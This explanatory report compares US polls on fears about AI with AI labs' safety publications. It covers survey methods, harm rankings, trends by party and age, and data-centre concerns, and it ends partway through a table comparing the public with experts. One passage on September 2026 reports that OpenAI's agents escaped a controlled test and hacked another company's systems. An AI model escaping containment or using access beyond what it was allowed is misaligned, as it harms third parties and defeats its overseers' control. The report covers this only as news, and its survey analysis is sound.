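# What the public fears from AI and what AI labs publish on

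## What polls and lab publications each measure

Public fears about artificial intelligence (AI) only partly overlap with the safety research of the companies that build it. Employment is the clearest example. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 71% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. But employment is not among the 11 categories that Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used to sort these companies' safety papers in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, or the eight that Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

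In this report, "AI labs" are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. They publish research papers, reports on new models and standing policies on severe risks, while pollsters ask people what they fear from AI.

The Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation where McClain and Park work, asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 what they expected to happen to jobs. The possible answers were more jobs, fewer jobs, not much difference and not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone close to retirement could expect fewer jobs without worrying about it, so the answers don't directly measure fear. Delaney and colleagues sorted papers by technical method, so the lack of an employment category partly reflects what they set out to count.

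### How pollsters measure concern

A rating question covers one harm at a time. In September 2026 pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", a question that Roser (2026) reprints in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Respondents pick a point on a scale, and pollsters can repeat the question for as many harms as the questionnaire has room for. Someone can say they are very concerned about every harm, so ratings are good for measuring how widespread a worry is but poor for finding out which worry comes first.

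A forced-choice question makes respondents pick the one, two or three harms that matter most. This produces a ranking, but a harm that everybody places second gets no votes if each person can pick only one. The ranking also depends on the list of options. In its guide to writing questions, Pew Research Center warns that the choice of options, their number, their description and their order can all influence the answers. If a pollster splits "false information" into "deepfakes" and "lies about elections", the votes for the original option are split between the two new ones. Pew guards against the effect of order by rotating some of the answers, as it did with "more jobs" and "fewer jobs".

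Open-ended questions give respondents no list of answers to choose from. Respondents answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories afterwards. Pew Research Center used this method in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, where respondents gave their main reason for seeing AI's risks or benefits as high or low. The method can reveal fears that no pollster thought to list, but it favours whatever comes to mind first. More people also skip open-ended questions because typing out a reason takes more effort than ticking a box, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains. Pollsters sometimes run an open-ended pilot first and use the most common answers to build the options for a later closed question.

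Small changes in format also affect poll results. Roser compared five American surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when there is one, which leaves fewer at either end. Results also depend on which subjects the pollster includes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered data centres and AI in the workforce, politics and the military. A closed questionnaire doesn't measure concern about a harm it omits, much as a count of papers doesn't measure research on employment if it has no category for it.

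All of these questions can leave out salience, which is how high an issue ranks among everything people care about. A voter who rates deepfakes as very worrying may still choose a candidate based on rent policy. Only a question that compares AI with issues such as housing, health care or crime can measure salience.

Poll results also depend on who answers. For a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from the population. Quinnipiac's staff call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. Pew and several other organisations keep standing online panels, which they recruit mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. The jobs figure comes from such a panel and has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, which covers chance variation in who is selected but not the effects of question wording.

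An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up. YouGov recruits its members through advertising and partnerships with websites. Such panels are fast and cheap, but as Gallup points out, nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included, and sampling theory relies on that probability. To compensate, YouGov weights its results, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. It can also use matching, which Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, describes for one YouGov survey. The firm draws a random target sample, then uses consumer and voter databases to find the panel member most similar to each person in it. Matching can remove differences that appear in those databases, but it may not remove differences in attitude. This is a weakness in polls about AI, because people who join online panels may well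 be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours of the same age and party.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on the same questionnaire given to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in total, in the summer of 2021. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, the figure was 3%.

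Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that a random draw is no longer a reliable sign of an accurate poll. They work for Verasight, a survey firm that runs polls both with and without random samples. They have a point, because a random draw determines who is invited but not who accepts. Still, Pew's comparison is a reason to trust probability samples more for measuring the exact level of worry. Rankings of harms may be less affected, since a panel that is less worried about everything could still rank the harms in the same order as the country does.

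### What the labs publish

Lab researchers write safety papers, often with university co-authors, mainly for other researchers. A paper may appear on the company's website, on a preprint server or at a conference. The motives are commercial as well as scientific. Delaney and colleagues list a reputation for safety, compliance with regulation and the chance that a safety technique also makes the product more useful.

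No official register of safety papers exists, so researchers who count them use different definitions. Delaney and colleagues counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI relevant to "safe AI development", which they define as building systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use. Strauss and colleagues included it, because they define safety and reliability research as work on the whole life of a product. They also covered Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, and separated pre-deployment research, which studies a model in the lab before release, from post-deployment research, which studies its effects once people use it. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* used a rougher method, in which a language model sorted lab publications into safety, capabilities or other by their titles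 alone. In what follows, a safety paper is whatever the study under discussion counts as one.

A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. (Model card is an older name for much the same thing.) The lab's own staff write it for customers, regulators, journalists and outside researchers, most of whom will never test the model themselves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that people from policymakers to end users rely on the published results, in part because reading them takes no computing power. Political pressure has also influenced these reports. AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included discussing "societal risks such as fairness and bias" in their public reports (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

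System cards are inherently limited because some of a model's effects depend on how people use it. Reuel and colleagues distinguish these effects on people and society from properties that a developer can often test without knowing how the model will be used, such as a tendency to produce hate speech or leak personal data. Effects on labour and inequality depend on use. Testing a model by itself won't show how many translators lose their clients over the next five years, for example, because that requires studying translators.

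Safety frameworks are standing policies with titles such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Frontier Safety Framework. In them, a lab names the severe risks it tracks, sets a threshold for each, and states what it will do when a model reaches that threshold. The threshold might be the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the response might be tighter security or a delayed release. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) stresses that companies design these policies internally, without public deliberation. The company's own managers are the first to use them, as a rule for deciding whether to go ahead, but governments and critics also read them as promises. A harm fits in a framework only if someone can say in advance what level of it, or of the ability behind it, should trigger action. A lab may therefore study a harm at length and still leave it out of its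 framework.

### The harm categories

To match poll answers with publications, the comparison needs one set of headings. The headings here stay close to the way pollsters and their respondents describe harms:

- jobs and inequality, including lower pay and a shift of income from workers to the owners of AI
- false information and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), along with the errors that chatbots present as fact
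- privacy and surveillance, whether by companies or by governments
- children, mental health and emotional reliance on chatbots
- weakening of human skills and relationships, such as the ability to write, to think a problem through or to make friends
- electricity and data centres, with their effects on power bills, water and the climate
- bias, meaning worse treatment or less accurate results for some groups of people
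- criminal and military misuse, including biological and cyber attacks
- loss of control and extinction, where AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop

Some harms could go under two headings. Hiring software that rejects women counts as bias, although a job is at stake. A cloned voice that tricks a pensioner into sending money counts as crime, while the same technique in an election campaign counts as false information. Reuel and colleagues treat the working conditions of content moderators and people who prepare training data as a separate subject, but here those conditions go under jobs. Catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or comparable damage from one event or process, has no heading of its own because it describes the size of a harm. It can arise from a biological attack or from loss of control, and those headings also cover much smaller incidents.

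Harm categories fit lab papers less closely. Delaney and colleagues use categories such as "enhancing human feedback" and "mechanistic interpretability", which is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. Understanding a model better might help its developers find bias or deception, or it might reveal nothing useful. Many safety papers belong to no single harm category, so assigning them to one takes guesswork.

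### Three meanings of "gap"

When critics speak of a gap between public fears and lab research, they may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that the labs publish nothing on a harm people fear. This is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, since a single paper is enough. It is also easy to make by mistake. If a count of publications has no category for employment, the labs may still have published on it, because the researchers who did the counting would have had no separate place to record those papers.

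A weaker claim is that a harm gets less attention than its place in the polls would suggest. A few papers on that harm do not refute this claim. Supporting it requires a full count of papers, sensible categories and a way to compare a ranking of fears with a ranking of topics.

The remaining possibility is that the labs do study the harm, but under a name other than safety. In March 2026, Anthropic published a paper by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory on the labour-market effects of AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since updated) cites it. Massenkoff and McCrory's paper is economics, so someone searching for technical safety research would pass over it. Counts of conference papers, which cover universities as well as labs, separate such work from safety on a larger scale. Silva and Oduro assign each paper to one main class and put work on labour, privacy,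 misinformation and the environment under AI ethics. They call the definitions their main design decision. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* likewise excludes ethics and fairness from its 17 subdomains of safety and puts them in a separate class. If a lab does the work under another heading, the question becomes whether that work has the staff, standing and influence over product decisions that safety research has.

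Poll results and publication shares are measured in different units, which makes it hard to use them to show that labs pay too little attention to a harm. If 70% of people said they were worried about each of the nine harms above, those shares would add up to 630%. Delaney and colleagues put each paper only in its best-fitting category, so their shares have to add up to 100%, and papers spread evenly over nine harms would come to about 11% each. Comparing 70% with 11% would make every harm look neglected, even if a lab had divided its work evenly. Forced-choice poll answers are easier to compare with the publication shares because they can also add up to 100%, but they are still shares of people rather than papers.

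Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, because a year's work by a large team counts the same as a short note. Strauss and colleagues divide the credit for joint work, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI, but this does not adjust for how much work the paper took. Paper counts also omit work that a lab does not publish, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why labs might keep safety research private, including commercial advantage and national security.

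Some public fears call for more research, but others call for a tax, a court ruling or a better unemployment scheme. Both paper counts also end well before the June 2026 poll, Delaney and colleagues' in July 2024 and Strauss and colleagues' in March 2025. It is safer to compare rankings, looking at which harms come near the top and bottom of each list. Even rankings depend on how the categories are drawn, since merging the fear of deepfakes with the fear of chatbot errors can move false information up several places without any change in opinion.

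## Polls that ask how worried people are about each harm

Six American pollsters asked about AI and jobs in 2026, and most people gave the pessimistic answer in every poll. The highest figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), an annual survey with Bentley University, in which 79% of adults said AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next 10 years. Only 6% expected more jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew's figure was 71% in June. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities. The figures were 65% for CBS News (2026) in mid-May and 63% for YouGov (2026) in February. In an April poll for Fox News, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation (Balara, 2026).

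Differences between the questions probably account for much of the spread. In Pew's poll, 14% said they were not sure. About 18% of YouGov's respondents did not choose any of the three answers "more jobs", "fewer jobs" or "no effect". The three answers in the CBS poll add up to 100%, but 18% expected AI to increase the number of jobs, roughly three times the share in the other polls. The time span doesn't explain Gallup's high figure, since Pew asked about a longer period, 20 years, which leaves more time for jobs to disappear.

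Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Among employed adults in Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 25% of respondents were very worried about the jobs they and their families depend on, 26% were somewhat worried, 25% were slightly worried and 24% were not worried at all. Among respondents with family incomes under $50,000, 56% were very or somewhat worried, compared with 47% of those with higher family incomes.

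### Privacy, deepfakes and other harms

People rate AI's effect on privacy about as negatively as its effect on jobs. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy, a larger share than said it hurts jobs.

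The most detailed ratings of false information and human skills are a year older. In late June, YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens from its opt-in panel how concerned they were about several effects of AI. Of these, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 50% about growing dependence on technology, 49% about the loss of creativity and drive, and 46% about a decline in face-to-face contact. The survey didn't ask how concerned people were about bias, but 57% had little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions.

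Quinnipiac asked about several other harms in terms of whether people approved of a use of AI or thought it would do more harm than good. In its March poll of 1,397 adults, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, while opinion on health care was almost even (45% more harm, 43% more good). A narrow majority (51%) opposed letting the military use AI to select targets. An AI data centre in their own community was opposed by 65%, and of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Opposition to a data centre nearby isn't quite the same as worry about AI, since 41% of the opponents also cited noise.

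The table below groups the main results by harm. It is not a ranking, because expecting a harm, being very concerned about it and being at least somewhat concerned about it are different measures.

| Harm from AI | Share of adults | What the share measures | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in the US | 79% | expect it within 10 years | Gallup, 2026 |
| Loss of jobs the family relies on | 51% | very or somewhat worried | YouGov, May 2026 |
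| Own job becoming obsolete | 30% (of employed adults) | very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Deepfakes | 63% | very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
| Less secure personal information | 71% | expect it | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Damage to education | 64% | expect more harm than good | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Dependence on technology | 50% | very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
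| Loss of creativity and drive | 49% | very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
| Less face-to-face contact | 46% | very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
| Threat to human survival | 73% | very or somewhat concerned (38% very) | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| End of the human race | 43% | very or somewhat concerned (16% very) | YouGov, June 2025 |

Some higher figures from early 2026 don't belong in the table because they measure concern about the effects of technology in general, not AI specifically. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March and found that 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Someone worried about children's development may well have been thinking of phones or social media. In the same survey, more people saw a negative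 effect on society from social media (53%) than from AI (43%). The survey also found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which includes nuclear weapons as well as AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

bdnews24's *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters story, lists some of the alarming announcements about AI that came close together in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI said its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A researcher left Anthropic over the danger that AI might pose to humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and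 Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. By 20 September, 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development.

The polls taken that month found widespread fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% were almost certain that it could, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

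Not all of that 73% were thinking of AI systems that escape human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In a comparison with lab research, concern about survival therefore belongs partly under criminal and military misuse.

These polls don't show how much the fear grew that month, because Quinnipiac's March release has no result on human survival to compare with the 73%. YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, and concern fell before rising again. In April, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov (2023) found 43%. The share was 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and 37% in March 2025 before returning to 43% that June.

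The June 2025 figure predates the September warnings by more than a year, so it is a poor baseline for measuring their effect. Worry about human extinction has been growing among American liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

In Britain, too, YouGov recorded growing concern when warnings about AI were in the news. After tracking the question for six years, YouGov (2023) found a 10-point increase in the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival. That year, the Center for AI Safety published a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, after a new series of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further increase in concern.

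### Trends and false trends

A change in the figures is most trustworthy when the same pollster repeats the same question, as several American pollsters did in 2025 and 2026.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew): more concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| McClain and Park (Pew): fewer jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: fewer jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
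| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| bdnews24 (Reuters/Ipsos): negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

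Most of the measured increase came before the warnings. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, then stayed about level through September. The Reuters/Ipsos figure reached its highest level since the question began in March, but its 3-point rise from August to September could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 points.

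General unease is also older than a comparison with 2025 suggests. Gallup's 39% is almost the same as the 40% it recorded in 2023, before two years of improving attitudes. Pew didn't record that improvement. Its share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The evidence of a real increase is better for expectations of job losses, which rose when Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac repeated their questions. YouGov is a partial exception, because its figure of 63% in February 2026 had not changed significantly since September 2025.

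Anger may be growing faster than worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half described themselves as worried, and the share was nearly the same among daily users (48%).

Comparing different pollsters' results can produce trends that don't exist. In February 2026 Pew found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov found 71% in May, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found 64% in late September. Together, these figures would suggest that alarm rose in the spring and fell just as the warnings came. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the other two polls gave an opinion. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%. Results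 can also differ between similar questions from the same firm. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about speed three weeks after its May poll, 59% of political independents answered "too fast", compared with 69% in the earlier poll.

In a 2023 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stronger regulation, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 76% believed that it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The second figure is higher than Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026, but the difference doesn't show that fear of extinction eased in those three years. AIPI asked voters whether a threat was possible, while Quinnipiac asked adults whether they were concerned about one, and people can believe in a danger without worrying about it. The share is much lower when a poll asks how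 likely the danger is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

Results on slowing AI down vary just as much. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of people in its own 2023 survey thought AI development was too fast, and cites an AIPI result from the same year in which 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. The gap between these two results is bigger than most of the changes in the table above. In September 2026, 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said that slowing development would be a good thing. Quinnipiac offered four options that month, and 47% chose slowing down while another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. AIPI (2026)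 asked about policy directly in a June questionnaire, which described government tests of new models before release and named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as the dangers to look for. Answers to such a question measure support for a safeguard, and its examples may remind people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about.

### Party and age

In 2023, Democrats and Republicans feared AI about equally. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's account of the AIPI figures, reports that 75% of Democratic voters and 78% of Republican voters saw AI as a possible threat to human existence. At the end of 2024, Rutgers still found more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (45%) confident that AI would act in the public interest.

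Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap between 18 and 21 September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. In AP-NORC's late September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap shrinks when milder answers are included. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

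Age differences have changed even more. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026, the share had risen to 55% among the younger group and was still 59% among the older one. Gallup found a similar shift in the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good, which rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, above the national figure of 39%. This is one of the firmest trends in the polls because Pew and Gallup each repeated their own questions.

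Poll results differ on which age group is most pessimistic about work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, with 81% of those born between 1997 and 2008 expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In Gallup's poll, 75% of adults under 30 expected job losses, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. In Pew's poll, all age groups under 65 were within two points of each other. The samples for single age groups are much smaller than the full polls, so some of this disagreement may be chance.

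Polls also conflict on which age group is more worried about the speed of AI. In YouGov's May poll, respondents aged 65 or older were more likely to say AI was moving too fast (79%) than those under 30 (64%). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the reverse from the AP-NORC poll in September, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. Young people's opinions may have changed over the summer, but the difference could also come from the polls using different panels.

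### Why ratings hardly rank the harms

Nearly every harm that pollsters list can worry a majority of people. YouGov's survey on technology included six social harms that worried between 74% (political polarisation) and 84% (misinformation) of respondents. Privacy came one point below misinformation, a difference far too small to show which worries people more.

Ratings also tend to rise together. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned rose by five points for each of four harms in YouGov's poll: deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and less face-to-face contact. The order stayed the same. It seems more likely that people soured on AI in general, or that the June sample happened to include more worried people, than that each fear grew by the same amount for a separate reason.

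Counting only the strongest answers helps somewhat to show which harms worry people most. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 16% about the end of the human race, a gap much too wide to be due to chance. Comparing AI with other dangers also helps. In April 2023, 46% worried that AI would end humanity, but YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans.

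Ratings also help identify harms that few people take seriously. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI. The possibility of AI systems suffering came last, by a margin too large to be explained by chance variation in the sample.

People often give similar ratings to the harms they take seriously. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. This makes the ratings hard to compare with lab research. The labs publish far more safety research on control than on employment, but the ratings don't show which of the two the public would put first.

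## How the ranking changes when people must choose or answer freely

Only a poll that makes people choose between control of AI and employment can show which the public would put first. The Quinnipiac University Poll came close in September 2026 when it asked respondents to choose between people using AI to do harm (52%) and autonomous AI agents (33%), but it did not offer job loss as an option. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

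### Forced choices and the lists behind them

In one poll from early 2026, Americans seemed more worried about electricity than about losing their jobs. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported that 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss "as AI improves". Public First, a London polling company, ran the *Politico* poll of 2,093 adults online from 16 to 19 January.

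Draeger misdescribed the poll question. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that the poll asked for the main drawback of building data centres in the United States. Other answers included the cost to taxpayers, noise and environmental damage. Someone who dreads losing a job to a chatbot might still have answered "electricity prices", because the question was about data centres. The poll therefore can't be used to rank power bills against job loss as harms of AI. Even with this question, 30% of respondents aged 18 to 24 chose job losses, more than chose either of the electricity answers.

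Polls about data centres also produce different rankings of concerns. Issues & Insights (2026) asked people in late July which of six effects would concern them most if a large data centre were built near their community. Higher electricity costs were chosen by 37%, and greater demand on the grid by 21%. Among people who oppose data centres where they live, Gallup found that half cited the drain on resources, 22% cited quality of life and one in five cited higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. Some of the difference arises because Gallup's "resources" category includes energy use as well as water and the environment.

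A Harvard and MIT poll measured the importance of each concern by how closely it matched people's views of data centres. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports that the estimated effect of electricity prices fell by about half once the researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in the community. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. In Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere expressed surprise that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices. This method can pick up concerns that people don't name when asked, but it can also mislead, because someone who already dislikes a project may expect it to spoil the neighbourhood.

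Fraud may rank first when people can choose it from a list. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, describes a survey in which the pollster JL Partners asked more than 3,000 people for their top three concerns about AI. Falling for an AI-enabled fraud was the most common choice, at 37%, and 18% chose political bias.

Respondents may also get information before they choose. AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes a survey of 1,481 voters, apparently from June 2024. AIPI told them about the priorities in a Senate roadmap for AI policy, then asked them to rank their own. Keeping AI from America's adversaries came first with 67%, followed by safety testing with 63%, while federal funding for AI research got 30%. The shares total far more than 100%, so they can't include only first-place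 rankings. A voter who had never thought about foreign adversaries could still rank that priority first after reading about it.

People's policy priorities can also differ from their fears because they may doubt that a government can prevent the harm they fear most. In Anthropic's Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over (2026), job loss was the most common fear, but privacy and child safety were the only two of eight policy areas where a majority wanted more than a minimal government role.

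### Answers in people's own words

When people explain their fears in their own words, job loss can rank much lower. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's risks for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* gives the main reasons this group wrote down. The most common was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%) and crime or other malicious uses (11%). New Space Economy (2025) reports that 9% cited job loss.

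These are shares of the 57%, so about 15% of all adults gave the leading reason and about 5% gave job loss. The low figure for job loss is consistent with majorities expecting AI to reduce employment, because someone can expect job losses and still have another main reason for thinking AI is dangerous.

Pew's category for control is also broader than what AI researchers mean by loss of control. One answer Pew printed under that heading came from a man who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. Others were probably thinking of films, as Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

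In February 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 voters to describe how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Job loss came first in its report, *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, with roughly one in five of those who answered mentioning lost jobs or the concentration of wealth. False information came second and the decline of human skills third. Dozens of people, disproportionately younger women, brought up water, energy or data centres.

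The question wording may explain much of the contrast with Pew. People asked about the next five years have to make a forecast, and layoffs are easy to forecast. Pew asked why AI was risky for society, which may have led people to think about character and relationships. Opinion may also have changed in the eight months between the surveys, since other polls recorded growing expectations of job losses over that period.

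In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 members of its panel what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The most common worry was about the accuracy and bias of information. Corporate responsibility came up in 32% of the interviews, work and the economy in 29%, privacy in 21%, long-term existential risk in 20%, and effects on the environment and local communities in 12%. An interview could run to 12 questions, so people could raise several subjects. Asking about company leaders probably led more of them to talk about corporate behaviour. YouGov gave the comments about the environment an average sentiment score of 2.9 out of 10, among the most negative for any subject.

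Answers also depend on whether a question is about society or about the respondent's own life. Travis M. compared the two in *What concerns people about AI?*, the technical report on the Clearer Thinking study. Of 403 participants, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. When each person's two answers are compared, 43% were more concerned about society, 54% were equally concerned about both and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Pew's written answers were about society, so they may underrepresent harms that people fear mainly for themselves.

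In the Clearer Thinking study, people rated a fixed list of 16 harms, so no other harm could come first. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control received the highest ratings, with job loss fourth. The list had no item for the loss of human skills, which came first in Pew's results, or for data centres. A single factor, roughly a person's general level of worry about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, which helps explain why ratings separate harms so poorly.

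### AI among other fears

Chapman University surveys Americans every year about a long list of fears, from catching flu to nuclear war. In 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Corrupt government officials ranked first and another world war second. AI harming the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which were 18th. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked lower but still in the top 25.

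Tangermann (2026) emphasised in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* that AI had outranked the fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. The year before, no AI item reached the top 10 in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025). But that survey's alphabetical list has only one entry under artificial intelligence, replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2%. The AI questions about politics and the economy were therefore probably new in 2026, so their high rankings can't be read as a rise from the year before.

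Small differences can also move a fear several places. In 2025, the fears ranked third to tenth ranged from 58.2% to 52.7%. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top 10 gives an incomplete picture. Still, the 2026 result is good evidence that AI can rank alongside older fears, especially since Chapman collected the data in spring, before the warnings of September.

Fear of AI doesn't necessarily make it a leading political issue. In the January *Politico* poll, the cost of living was people's top concern, with 50%, followed by the poor state of the economy. Plautz and Marshall report that data centres ranked low among the top issues facing America, although nearly half of respondents expected them to become a campaign issue in their area within five years. AI as a whole might rank higher than data centres, but AIPI, which has an interest in AI becoming a bigger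 issue, acknowledged that AI was less salient than other topics. The poll and AIPI's statement both predate September 2026, when AI was much more prominent in the news.

### The public, AI experts and Claude users

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of the public with experts. It draws on surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The table gives the shares who were extremely or very concerned.

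| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
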